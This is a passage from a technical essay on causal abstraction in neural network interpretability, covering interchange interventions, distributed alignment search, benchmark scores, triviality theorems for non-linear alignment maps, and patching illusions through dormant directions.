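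The meaning of "B1 causes the answer" is less clear when the error isn't 0. Woodward discusses two definitions. Under the weaker one, the usual interventionist test, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. By this definition, total cholesterol causes heart disease even in version 1. The stronger definition requires that, for some pair of values, every intervention that changes X from the first to the second has the same effect on Y. Woodward regards both as legitimate uses of "cause". In *Downward Causation and Levels* he is stricter, and says that a variable is a cause only if all or almost all the realisers of a value have the same effect.

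Even the stronger of the two definitions requires less than the equation does. Suppose both pairs match and the network is in its natural state. Every change of B1 from "same" to "different" turns the answer from "yes" to "no", so B1 counts as a cause whether or not 1, 1 is permitted. Setting B1 to "same" is the only intervention on B1 that can give either answer. B1 can therefore count as a cause even if one of its values has no definite effect.

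Woodward allows several ways to relax conditional irrelevance. The condition might hold for almost all low-level states, or for those likely to occur. It might also hold only approximately, with the high-level variable accounting for most of the variation in the effect. Woodward acknowledges that relaxing the condition means allowing some ambiguous manipulations again. *Autonomy generalised* builds on his account and likewise allows for cases where some, but not all, low-level details still matter.

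Whether the details matter can also depend on how precisely the effect is described. Suppose readings of 3 and 5 on the grammatical-number axis both count as plural, and both make "are" more likely than "is", but 5 does so by a larger margin. "Plural" then has a definite effect on which verb is more likely, but not on the exact probability of "are".

A claim about a single output can be true even when the general claim has exceptions. If the network answered "no" with h1 and h2 at 1, 0, and would have answered "yes" with them at 0, 0, then it answered "no" because B1 was "different" rather than "same". The odd behaviour at 1, 1 is irrelevant, because that pattern was neither the actual state nor the comparison. This defence works only if the claim specifies which realiser is used for comparison.

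An average error doesn't show which outputs a high-level variable explains. B1 could make the right prediction 90% of the time in two networks for different reasons. In one, a tenth of the realisers always have the wrong effect and the rest always have the right one. The researcher may be able to correct this by assigning that tenth to a different value. In the other, every realiser has the wrong effect for a tenth of the second pairs. Reassigning realisers won't help, because the answer depends on something about the second pair that the high-level model leaves out.

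## Interchange interventions: what a passed test shows

Researchers usually test a high-level variable with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the source, and record some internal quantity. They then run the same network on another input, the base, with that quantity fixed at the recorded value. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives an example in which the source is "The capital of France is" and the base is "The capital of Germany is". If patching one component makes the model answer "Paris" to the Germany prompt, that component carries information that affects the answer.

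The source input also determines what the recorded value means, so a pattern recorded from a source input with a mismatched first pair counts as "different". Lorenz and Tull suggest that using only values the network produces is more natural than setting arbitrary ones, although combining values from two runs may still create a state that no input produces.

### A patch worked by hand

In one test of the small network for the two-pair task, the base input is two diamonds and two smiling faces. Both pairs match, so h1 to h4 are all 0 and the output is "yes". The source input is a diamond and a circle, followed by two smiling faces, so h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Writing these two values into the base run makes the first hidden layer 1, 0, 0, 0. The sum before the last ReLU is then 0.01, so the network outputs "no". In the high-level model, B1 takes its source value, "different", and B2 keeps its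 base value, "same". The high-level model also outputs "no", so the network passes this test.

This is a weak test because the right answer for the source is also "no", so the network would have passed even if the patch had carried over everything about the source. A better source is a diamond and a circle, then a smiling and a frowning face. The network answers "yes" to both this source and the base, but the high-level model predicts "no" when only B1 comes from the source. Patching h1 and h2 gives "no", as predicted. Patching all four units would give 1, 0, 1, 0 and the answer "yes", so this source shows that h1 and h2 carry B1 without B2.

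Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes. Let D be a set of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, and let G be the group of activations aligned with the high-level variable X. Then

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which N(b, G from s) = H(b, X from s)) / (number of pairs in D),

where N is the network's answer and H is the high-level model's. If the base and the source are always the same input, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*, IIA is just the ordinary measure of how often the two models agree.

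The 16 inputs give 256 pairs of base and source, and aligning B1 with h1 and h2 passes on all of them. But bad alignments can also score well above zero. B1 has the same value in the base and the source for half of the pairs, and the high-level model predicts no change for these, so a unit connected to nothing would score 50%. Aligning B1 with k3, which always has the right value on natural inputs but the wrong effects, gives 62.5%. If the researcher uses only pairs in which B1 differs, the unconnected unit scores 0% and k3 scores 25%, while h1 and h2 still score 100%.

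### Searching for the right directions

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which activations to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds them by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that also trains neural networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. It works as follows:

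1. The researcher picks a place in the network, such as one layer, and a number of dimensions k for the variable.
2. The search starts with k random directions at right angles to one another.
3. The program runs the network on a base and a source. It replaces the base's readings along the k directions with the source's, leaves all other directions alone, and lets the run continue.
4. The high-level model supplies the answer that should result when the variable takes its value from the source.
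5. Gradient descent turns the directions so that the patched network gives this answer a higher probability. The program repeats this with many pairs.
6. The researcher measures the IIA of the final directions, preferably on new pairs.

If the columns of the matrix R are the k directions, step 3 changes the base's activations to

a_new = a_base + R(Rᵀa_source − Rᵀa_base).

The search minimises the loss

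L(R) = −Σ log P_R(the high-level model's answer),

where the sum runs over the training pairs and P_R is the probability that the patched network gives to that answer. Only R changes during the search. The network's weights and the high-level model stay as they were.

In the earlier example of two neurons that hold a rotated mixture of a and b, the direction for a is (0.94, −0.34), and replacing the value along it changes a but not b. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version, Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

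Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the two-pair task. They used random lists of numbers as the items and trained small networks with three hidden layers until the networks were 100% accurate on new items. With B1 and B2 as the high-level variables, the best DAS alignment in the first hidden layer had an IIA of 100%, while no alignment with separate groups of neurons exceeded 73%. In the third hidden layer, DAS scored about 50%, no better than chance, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

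They also tried a rival high-level model, in which the only intermediate variable is the identity of the first item. This model also solves the task, because it does all the comparing in the last step, but it scored only about 50% in every layer. So the test can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. The published scores are the best of three runs on the pairs used for the search, so the 100% is weaker evidence than the same score on new pairs would be. The scores near 50% are more convincing, because DAS optimises for high scores.

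### Scores on language models

Researchers now usually compare methods using MIB, a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). In one half of it, researchers are given high-level models for several tasks and must find the models' variables inside language models.

Much of the work went into choosing pairs of base and source questions that could distinguish the high-level variables. For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base has choices A to D and the right answer is the fourth, while the source has choices P to S and the right answer is the second. The model should answer "B" if a patch from the source carries the position, and "Q" if it carries the letter. If both questions had used the letters A to D, the answer would have been "B" in either case.

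For addition, the variable records whether to carry a one. With "17+25=" as the base and "30+47=" as the source, replacing only this variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives IIA in the best layer of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. The "neurons" column is for a method that learns which individual neurons to patch. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that re-express activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

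| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder features | All activations at that place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Letter of the right answer | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carrying a one | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| Country of a named city | 64% | 59% | 57% | 53% |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since it is the only method that uses the high-level model to build its features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons. Scores for the carry-the-one variable were low, and Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not have this variable, or may encode it in a way that linear directions can't capture.

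In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team improved on the earlier scores with low-dimensional and non-linear projections (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). DAS is still used, for example in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

A score like 65% is hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a high-level model that passes 70% of the tests is mostly right or completely misleading. A score of 100% also needs interpreting, even when the search for the alignment map was strict enough to make the score meaningful.

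### Setting B1 and setting its activations

Patching h1 and h2 from a source with a mismatched first pair sets B1 to "different". These are two descriptions of one intervention, the second supplied by the alignment map. Every intervention on B1 is fat-handed in this way, because it also changes the activations, so no result could support "B1 caused the answer" over "the activations caused the answer". Choosing between them requires a philosophical argument. *PLOT* (2026), which presents a method for locating variables, is careful to say that it looks for a "handle", which specifies which parts of the network to modify and how, rather than a map from the network's states to the values of a high-level variable.

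A perfect score does show that the exact pattern doesn't matter once B1 is fixed, because B1 would have failed if 1, 0 and 0, 1 had different effects. But it doesn't show whether the network has already computed the high-level variable at the patched location. Suppose the small network had an extra layer that only copied the four inputs. Patching the copies of the first two items from a source would pass every test for B1, even though the network hasn't compared the items yet, because later layers compare the patched values.

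Geiger and colleagues found a case like this in BERT. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "A man is talking to someone in a taxi", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing instruments" doesn't follow from "The people are not playing sitars". Their high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. Using DAS, they found an alignment in layer 9 with an IIA of 100%.

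They then searched the entailment variable's subspace for a smaller subspace that held only the identity of a word, and succeeded with scores of 97% and 98%. They concluded that the larger subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test gave a perfect score. The same check on the two-pair networks scored about 50%, so those networks had kept whether the first two items matched and discarded what the items were.

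Pîslar and colleagues found the same thing when they trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and looked for the total in each of its 12 layers. The test for the total scored 100% in every layer. But in the first four layers they could also locate each of the three numbers separately, which suggests that the model had not yet added anything. They call the high-level model whose only variable is the total "trivial", because it passes wherever the patched subspace carries everything the output depends on. The perfect scores in MIB for the letter of the right answer call for the same caution, since patching all the activations at one place was enough to get 100%.

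Patching can help show whether the subspace holds the individual features that make up the variable or only the result computed from them. If it holds the features, a researcher can patch one and leave the others unchanged, but if it holds only the result, no part of it will behave like an individual feature.

### Copies of a variable

A perfect score also doesn't distinguish what makes up a variable from what the variable causes. In an invented example, a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1. A unit h copies x, a later unit h′ copies h, and the output y copies h′. In the high-level model, x sets a variable V and V sets y. The table shows what happens when the base is 0 and the source is 1.

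| Intervention | h | h′ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch h | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h′ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h and h′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h, hold h′ at its base value | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting V to 1 in the high-level model makes y equal to 1. The corresponding intervention on the network has the same effect whether the researcher aligns V with h, h′ or both, and all three alignments have an IIA of 100%. But V is something different in each. If h makes up V, then h′ is an effect of V. If h′ makes up V, then h is a cause of V. If h and h′ together make up V, then the causal step from h to h′ is inside V.

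The network computes h before h′, and changing h′ leaves h as it was, so h causes h′. A variable has its value at the same time as whatever makes it up, so if V belongs to the earlier stage, h makes it up and h′ is an effect. But the high-level model has only one stage between input and output, so it doesn't specify which stage of the network V belongs to.

The researcher can also break the copy, as in the last row. With h at 1 and h′ held at 0, the output is 0, so h affects the output only through h′. This result counts against treating the two units as a single two-valued variable, because neither value corresponds to h being 1 while h′ is 0. The usual test never produces that state because it patches both units from the same source. A high-level model with two variables, V1 for h and V2 for h′, gets every row right.

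Interchange interventions can distinguish a variable h from some of its effects. If the output depended directly on h and h′ were an unused copy of h, patching h′ would change nothing, so h′ would fail the test. But the test can't distinguish h from an effect that lies on the causal path from h to the output.

Such chains are common in transformers, because what one layer adds to the residual stream stays there for later layers unless something removes it. Pîslar and colleagues found the same number in each of the first four layers, and the simplest explanation is that the model carried one number forward rather than representing it four separate times. A report that a variable "is in layer 3" may therefore identify only one link in a chain.

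A researcher can break the copy in a transformer by patching the variable in layer 3 and restoring the matching subspace in layer 4 to its base value. If the output returns to its base value, the layer 3 copy acted only through the layer 4 copy. If some effect remains, the layer 3 copy acts through another route, perhaps because an attention head in layer 4 has already moved the information to another token.

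### Inputs that always agree

Patching is a much weaker test of what sets a variable than of what the variable does to the output. In one example, a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X4 copies X2 but affects nothing else. So X1 causes the output and X2 is irrelevant. But suppose X1 and X2 always agree, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The natural alignment matches Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5. A wrong alignment, which matches Y1 with the irrelevant X2 instead, also passes every test. On the input (0, 0), for example, setting X3 to 1 makes the output 1. Under the wrong alignment, the network's state is then Y1 = 0, Y2 = 1, Y3 = 1, and setting Y2 to 1 in the high-level model gives the same values. The other combinations of input and intervention match too. Anyone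 who trusts this alignment will conclude that X2 causes the output, and will predict an output of 0 on the input (1, 0), where the network gives 1.

A defender of causal abstraction can reply that no test on a limited set of inputs shows anything about other inputs. For any network that passes, someone could build another that behaves the same on the tested inputs but differently on a new one. The failure on (1, 0) is therefore unsurprising, because every causal inference needs some assumption about the range of cases.

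That is true, but it only addresses prediction, and the puzzle is also about explanation. Even on the input (1, 1), the output is 1 because X1 is 1, whereas the wrong alignment gives X2 as the reason. Adding the condition "X1 equals X2" to the high-level model doesn't fix this. An explanation may reasonably be limited to typical inputs, and the condition would make all the predictions correct, but X2 would still not be a cause.

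The puzzle does not refute the interventionist idea of causation. "The output was 1 because X2 was 1" implies that changing X2 alone would have changed the output, and it wouldn't have. The wrong alignment passes only because the permitted interventions set the middle variable and never give the inputs different values. The definition of causal abstraction allows that restriction, so it is up to the researcher to lift it. This is often easy in a network, where the researcher can feed in (1, 0) even if that input never occurs in ordinary use. Ordinary patching already separates variables inside the network that agree on every input. For instance, aligning Y2 with X4 would fail because patching X4 has no effect.

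In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in GPT-2 small, which they trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons that are each true half the time. Using DAS, they found a place in layer 7 that scored 78% for the final answer. To find out why, they connected two inputs in a graph if patching worked in both directions, then looked for large groups in which nearly every pair was connected.

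One group contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so a feature that tracks only C also matches the final answer. The other group contained mostly inputs where "A and B" was true, which makes the answer "true" whatever C is. Patching worked well within each group and badly between them. A feature that tracks only C would score 100% within each group, 50% between them and 81% overall, which is close to the 78% DAS scored.

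Anyone who tested only the first group would have seen a nearly perfect score and misnamed the feature. Mixing the groups exposed the mistake and showed that the high-level model lacked a variable for "A and B". When Li and colleagues added one, DAS located it almost perfectly at another position in the same layer.

A common precaution can hide this kind of error. Mueller and colleagues and Li and colleagues drop the inputs the model gets wrong, so that failures at the task don't count as failures of the explanation. But suppose the task is to output X2 and the network has learned to output X1. It answers (0, 0) and (1, 1) correctly and the other two inputs wrongly. Dropping its mistakes leaves only the inputs on which X1 and X2 agree, so the network passes the test as if it output X2. This hardly matters when a model is right 99.7% of the time, as in the "(A and B) or C" task. But in MIB,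 Google's Gemma-2 2B answered only 79% of the easier science questions correctly, so dropping its mistakes removes about a fifth of the possible bases before any patching starts. Checking whether the high-level model can predict those mistakes is an easy way to find out if it has the wrong variable.

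## When any network can be matched to any algorithm

DAS looks for variables only among rotations of a network's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible translation, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test almost uninformative. Under fairly mild assumptions, if a network solves a task, some translation makes it pass every interchange intervention for any algorithm that solves the same task.

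### An older argument about rocks

Philosophers met this problem earlier when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. An early answer was that the object's states must match the program's states, in the same order. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A while a rock warms by a tenth of a degree each minute. If someone labels the rock's first temperature A, its second B and its third A, the rock has "run" the program. Philosophers call these objections triviality arguments because they imply that nearly every object runs nearly every program.

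David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that running a program takes more than the right sequence of labels. On his account, each component of the program's state needs its own part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do. The rock does not run the program because it has no separate parts that interact in this way.

Causal abstraction is a stricter version of Chalmers's idea. Geiger and colleagues consider the new theorem a stronger triviality argument because it works even against this stricter version.

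### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. Someone could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts, because each is a finite string of tokens.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
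4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

For example, the proof can map a network that solves the two-pair task to an algorithm that uses B1 and B2. The map first gives the activations in a layer new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. There are always enough values for this, because there are more real numbers than any list can hold. The map then assigns one of these coordinates to B1. Because the coordinate's value identifies the input, it also determines whether the first pair matches.

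Suppose a researcher patches B1 from source number 12 into base number 5. The new coordinates have "12" in B1's place and "5" everywhere else. No input produces this combination, so the map's builder can choose which activations represent it. The builder works out what the algorithm would output with B1 from input 12 and everything else from input 5, then picks unused activations that make the network produce that output. There are infinitely many of these, so the builder never runs out. Doing this for every combination, layer by layer, produces a map that passes every test.

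The map is reversible, as the definition requires, but it contains the algorithm's answer for every patch. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into that answer.

The second assumption matters because even an unrestricted map can't recover information that a network has discarded. The small hand-built network for the two-pair task doesn't satisfy this assumption. Its units h1 and h2 are both 0 whether the first pair is two diamonds or two circles. Suppose the algorithm's only intermediate variable is the identity of the first item, and a researcher sets it to "diamond". The first pair should still match if it was two diamonds, but should stop matching if it was two circles. Since these two inputs have the same activations in that layer, a patch there has the same result for both, and no map can pass both tests.

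Trained networks seem to discard much less information. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they trained. They also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, if one ignores rounding.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn three kinds of map and compared them. An identity map leaves the neurons as they are and picks groups of them. A linear map rotates the activations first, as DAS does. The third kind is a reversible neural network, whose input can be recovered from its output. It becomes more powerful with more layers.

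They first trained small networks on the two-pair task. Linear maps for B1 and B2 scored much worse in the third layer than in the first two, as in the original DAS experiment. The reversible maps scored almost 100% in all three layers, so the linear maps may have scored low in the third layer only because no rotation separates the two comparisons there, not because the network has already merged them.

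The rival algorithm that stores only the first item again scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their reversible maps were too small, because the activations still seem to encode the first item.

The maps also worked on untrained networks. Small networks with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% for B1 and B2.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name. Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger ones learn the task in training, yet all four reached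 an IIA of 100% under the reversible maps when their weights were random. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before.

The largest model began to do the task well around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training started. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only when training was complete.

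These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Their results are possible because an untrained model's activations still encode the text, and a powerful map can learn to compare the names itself. The learning curve for the smallest untrained model fits this explanation, since the map's error stayed flat for about two thousand steps and then dropped suddenly. The language model's weights were fixed throughout, so only the map could have been learning the task.

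Researchers had the same trouble with probes, since a powerful enough probe can compute a property that the network never did. They proposed several remedies, such as testing how well a probe learns meaningless labels or penalising its complexity, but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of alignment map as a dilemma, because a simple map may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way, while a powerful one may find variables that aren't there. An untrained copy of the network is at least a useful comparison. If a method scores as well on the copy as on the trained network, its score isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

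### Several algorithms in one small network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be broken into simpler steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and to answer "true" if either holds.

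The network in their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search almost exhaustively. They matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without rotations. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

They also searched in the other direction, removing neurons and connections in every possible combination. This left 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

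When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

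These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat two locations for the same algorithm as incompatible explanations. In the earlier example of a unit h and its copy h′, all three perfect alignments described parts of one causal chain.

A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both passed. Even so, both sets of variables could be causes. One neuron might carry "at least one input is true" while another carries "the first without the second", and changing either might change the output. A researcher could then correctly cite either variable as a cause, but couldn't say that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other.

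Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control a network. Knowing how the network works requires stricter criteria, and simplicity alone didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

### A circuit that already has the answer

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. The map in the proof specifies which activations to set to get the effect of changing B1 but not B2. Interventionists hold that a good causal explanation provides this kind of control. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more someone could want if they are explaining only one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

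Their own example, a circuit called M*, makes this hard to accept. M* solves the two-pair task with two intermediate variables, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, just as B1 does. D2 records whether the two pairs show the same relation, which is already the answer, so the output copies D2 and D1 affects nothing.

A reversible translation nevertheless turns M* into the usual algorithm. B1 is D1, and D1 and D2 together determine B2. B2 has the same value as B1 if the answer is "yes" and the opposite value if it is "no".

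Suppose the input is a pair of diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face. D1 is "same" and D2 is "no". Setting D1 alone to "different" leaves the answer at "no", although the usual algorithm gives "yes" when B1 becomes "different". To match that result, the researcher must also set D2 to "yes". If the second pair had been two smiling faces, the same change to B1 would have required setting D2 to "no".

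So the researcher has to check the second pair to know how to change B1, which means the intervention in M* has to carry out part of the algorithm. In the earlier network with rotated inputs, changing a alone also meant adjusting both neurons, but by the same amounts whatever b was.

Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people will feel M* doesn't really use B1 and B2, but argue that the interventionist account doesn't support this feeling as long as the task is fixed. That seems too generous to the translation. It does provide control over D2, but anyone who knew which answer they wanted could set D2 without mentioning B1. The same is true of the untrained Pythia models, where the map finds activations that lead to the desired name.

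### Testing on new inputs

According to Geiger and colleagues, these maps do not generalise. People usually want an explanation to cover more than the behaviour they have already seen. Suppose a child can do the two-pair task with shapes and faces, and the proposed explanation is that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also manage with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If the child fails, whatever corresponded to B2 represented sameness only for some kinds of item.

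Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test on the largest Pythia model. In their main experiment, they trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both sets. When the two sets shared no names, they could no longer align the untrained model with the algorithm, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the reversible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

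This is good evidence that the map for the untrained model had learned facts about particular names. But a bad map could still pass on new inputs. The theorem covers all the inputs on the list, so for any network that meets its assumptions, a map that works for every name must exist. A better map, trained on more names, might learn to compare any two names and pass the test even if the network doesn't compare them. Failure on new inputs is therefore strong evidence against an alignment, but success is weaker evidence for one if the map is powerful.

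A test that is harder to pass by accident is whether the variable helps predict what the network does when nobody intervenes. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to find variables inside language models. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

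An alignment map can determine the activations in a patched run, but it doesn't affect an ordinary run. Someone could still train a powerful map, like a probe, to predict when a model will be right. But the predictions would have to remain accurate on kinds of input absent from the map's training data, and controlling the activations in patched runs doesn't help with that.

### Whether linear maps are special

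Most researchers avoid the triviality problem by allowing only linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores information in linear subspaces of its activations, such as Schiffman's grammatical-number axis. If this restriction were part of what it means for activations to make up a variable, the theorem would not be a problem.

There are good practical reasons for focusing on variables that lie along a direction. A layer typically starts by computing weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can extract such a variable in a single step. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb: if a linear method can decode information from one brain area, they assume other areas can easily use it.

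A linear map also leaves more of the computation to the network. Suppose M* keeps D1 and D2 in one neuron each, and the answer is "yes" whenever the second neuron is above a cutoff. Changing B1 from "same" to "different" should turn "yes" into "no" if the second pair matches, and "no" into "yes" if it doesn't. But a given movement along a fixed direction always shifts the second neuron the same way, whatever the second pair is. So no rotation can make this layer pass the tests for B1, and the alignment that passes with an unrestricted map would fail under DAS.

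Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide some evidence that linear structure depends on the algorithm. They try to determine whether two models work in the same way without first specifying what that way is. For each model, they make variants by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's. Two models get a high score if one resembles the other as closely as it resembles its own variants.

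They tried this on a task where the right algorithm was known, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built transformers by hand to carry out six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Scores were high between models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

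Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for indirect object identification and Pythia models use another. The average score between the two families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Since all the hand-built models gave nearly the same answers, linear similarity must reflect something about how the models reach those answers. But hand-built transformers may store their variables more neatly than trained ones do.

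A variable can still be made up of lower-level features without being linear in them. For example, a weather station might record how fast the air is moving east and how fast it is moving north. These two readings determine the wind's speed and direction, and the speed is clearly made up of the air's motion, yet no rotation of the readings puts speed on one axis and direction on the other. Raising the speed without changing the direction also requires a different adjustment to the readings for a north wind than for a west wind, so the same feature in M* doesn't show that a variable is spurious. Wind speed differs from D1 because things such as turbines respond to it, while nothing in M* responds to D1.

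Some networks store variables in the direction and length of a vector, much as an arrow can show the wind's direction and speed. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector gave each symbol's identity, and the length gave its position. DAS could easily miss variables like these. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) cites growing evidence that models' representations may be more complex than the linear representation hypothesis allows. It also warns that more flexible maps are more likely to find spurious variables, though linear maps sometimes find them too.

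Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with a representation divided into blocks, each of which determines one high-level variable, and ask which changes of coordinates preserve every possible abstraction of this kind. They prove that any reversible change within a block preserves them all, however non-linear, and so does moving the coordinates to new positions, as long as the researcher keeps track of which ones belong together. Every other change breaks at least one abstraction, although it may preserve others.

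Their example of an unsafe change is close to M*. Two variables, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are Y1, which records whether X1 and X2 differ, and Y2, which equals X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means copying Y2 into Y1 instead of setting Y1 to a fixed value. Recovering X1 requires both new coordinates, so X1 and X2 no longer have separate blocks.

Under this standard, the main test is whether a map mixes the blocks. Many rotations mix them, while many non-linear maps don't. The result also explains why researchers can ignore the exact coordinates inside a subspace that DAS finds. Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with autoencoders, which compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. They worked out how to change one concept in a reference autoencoder and transferred the edit to four others, where it had close to the intended effect.

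The theorem takes the blocks as given, but a trained network's blocks aren't labelled. Whether someone starts with the east and north readings or with speed and direction, switching to the other pair mixes the blocks they started with. Linear maps are a reasonable place to start looking for a network's blocks, because its layers can easily read variables found this way. But the idea that networks store the variables they use linearly is a hypothesis, and it could be true of one variable and false of another in the same model.

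## Interventions that succeed through pathways the model does not normally use

DAS searches for a direction along which a patch produces the predicted answer, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that even with a plain rotation, the search can find a direction the model doesn't use, because a patch can activate parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs.

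### How two useless directions make a useful one

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three units:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Makelov and colleagues call the unit h1 disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h2 dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Only h3 carries the input to the output.

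Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the units (h1, h2, h3) are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching only h1 or only h2 leaves the output unchanged, because the output does not depend on h1 and h2 is 0 in both runs.

But patching along the diagonal between h1 and h2 also gives 5. The reading on this diagonal is proportional to h1 + h2, which is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. The patch raises both units by the same amount, so each goes up by 2. This puts the units at (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output through h2, even though the difference between the two inputs came from h1.

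The same thing happens with any disconnected direction and any dormant direction at right angles to it. If v is the diagonal between them, patching along v changes the reading along the dormant direction by half the difference between the two inputs' readings along the disconnected direction.

Transformers have plenty of room for such interventions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP, the component that processes each token separately, computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the network.

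Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task, in which the model must supply the name that isn't repeated. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening sentence. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information to heads in layers 9 to 11, which use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute almost nothing. DAS still found a direction there that affected the answer.

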